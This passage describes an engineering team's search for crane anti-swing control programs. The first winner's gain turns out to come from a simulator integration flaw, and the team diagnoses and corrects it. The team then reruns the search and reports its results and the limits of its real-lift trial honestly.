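| Second simulator, new starts | −1.5 (−2.2 to −0.8) | +4.6 (3.9 to 5.3) |
| 40 pairs of real lifts | not run | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) |

The repeat runs suggest that about 2.5 points of the first winner's gain were luck. The further drop of 1.5 points on new starts could be overfitting or chance, because an average over 20 starts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The smaller gain with heavier loads has a clearer cause. The program starts braking at a fixed distance, which is too late for a heavier load.

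The program still beats the baseline in all of these tests and fails only in the second simulator. The program stops the crane abruptly and waits for the swing to die away. The first simulator uses implicit Euler integration, which calculates each step from the rates at the end of the step and wrongly removes energy from a swing. With a 5-metre cable and a time step of 0.05 seconds, a swing loses about 62% of its energy in ten seconds, even with no friction. When the team halves the time step, the loss falls to 39% and the program's gain on the new starts falls from 8.0 points to 3.3. This confirms the cause, so the team doesn't try the program on the real crane.

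The team corrects the integration, adds loads of 2 to 3 tonnes to the search, and runs it again with another 600 programs. These loads no longer count as a shifted condition, so the row for heavier loads now measures performance on new starts within the wider range. The team also draws new held-out starts, because the old ones helped to diagnose the first failure. It keeps the same second simulator and states in the report that it has used it twice.

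The second winner gained less in the search than the first, but most of its gain remains in every test. The report describes both searches and the cause of the first failure, and lists the number of programs scored (1,200) and the archive size (ten programs, with no re-scoring). The team claims an improvement of about 4 points for loads of up to 3 tonnes on this crane. None of the 40 real lifts with the new program ended in a dangerous swing, but a trial of that size can only rule out a failure rate above about 7%, so the team keeps an automatic cut-off that returns control to the old program.
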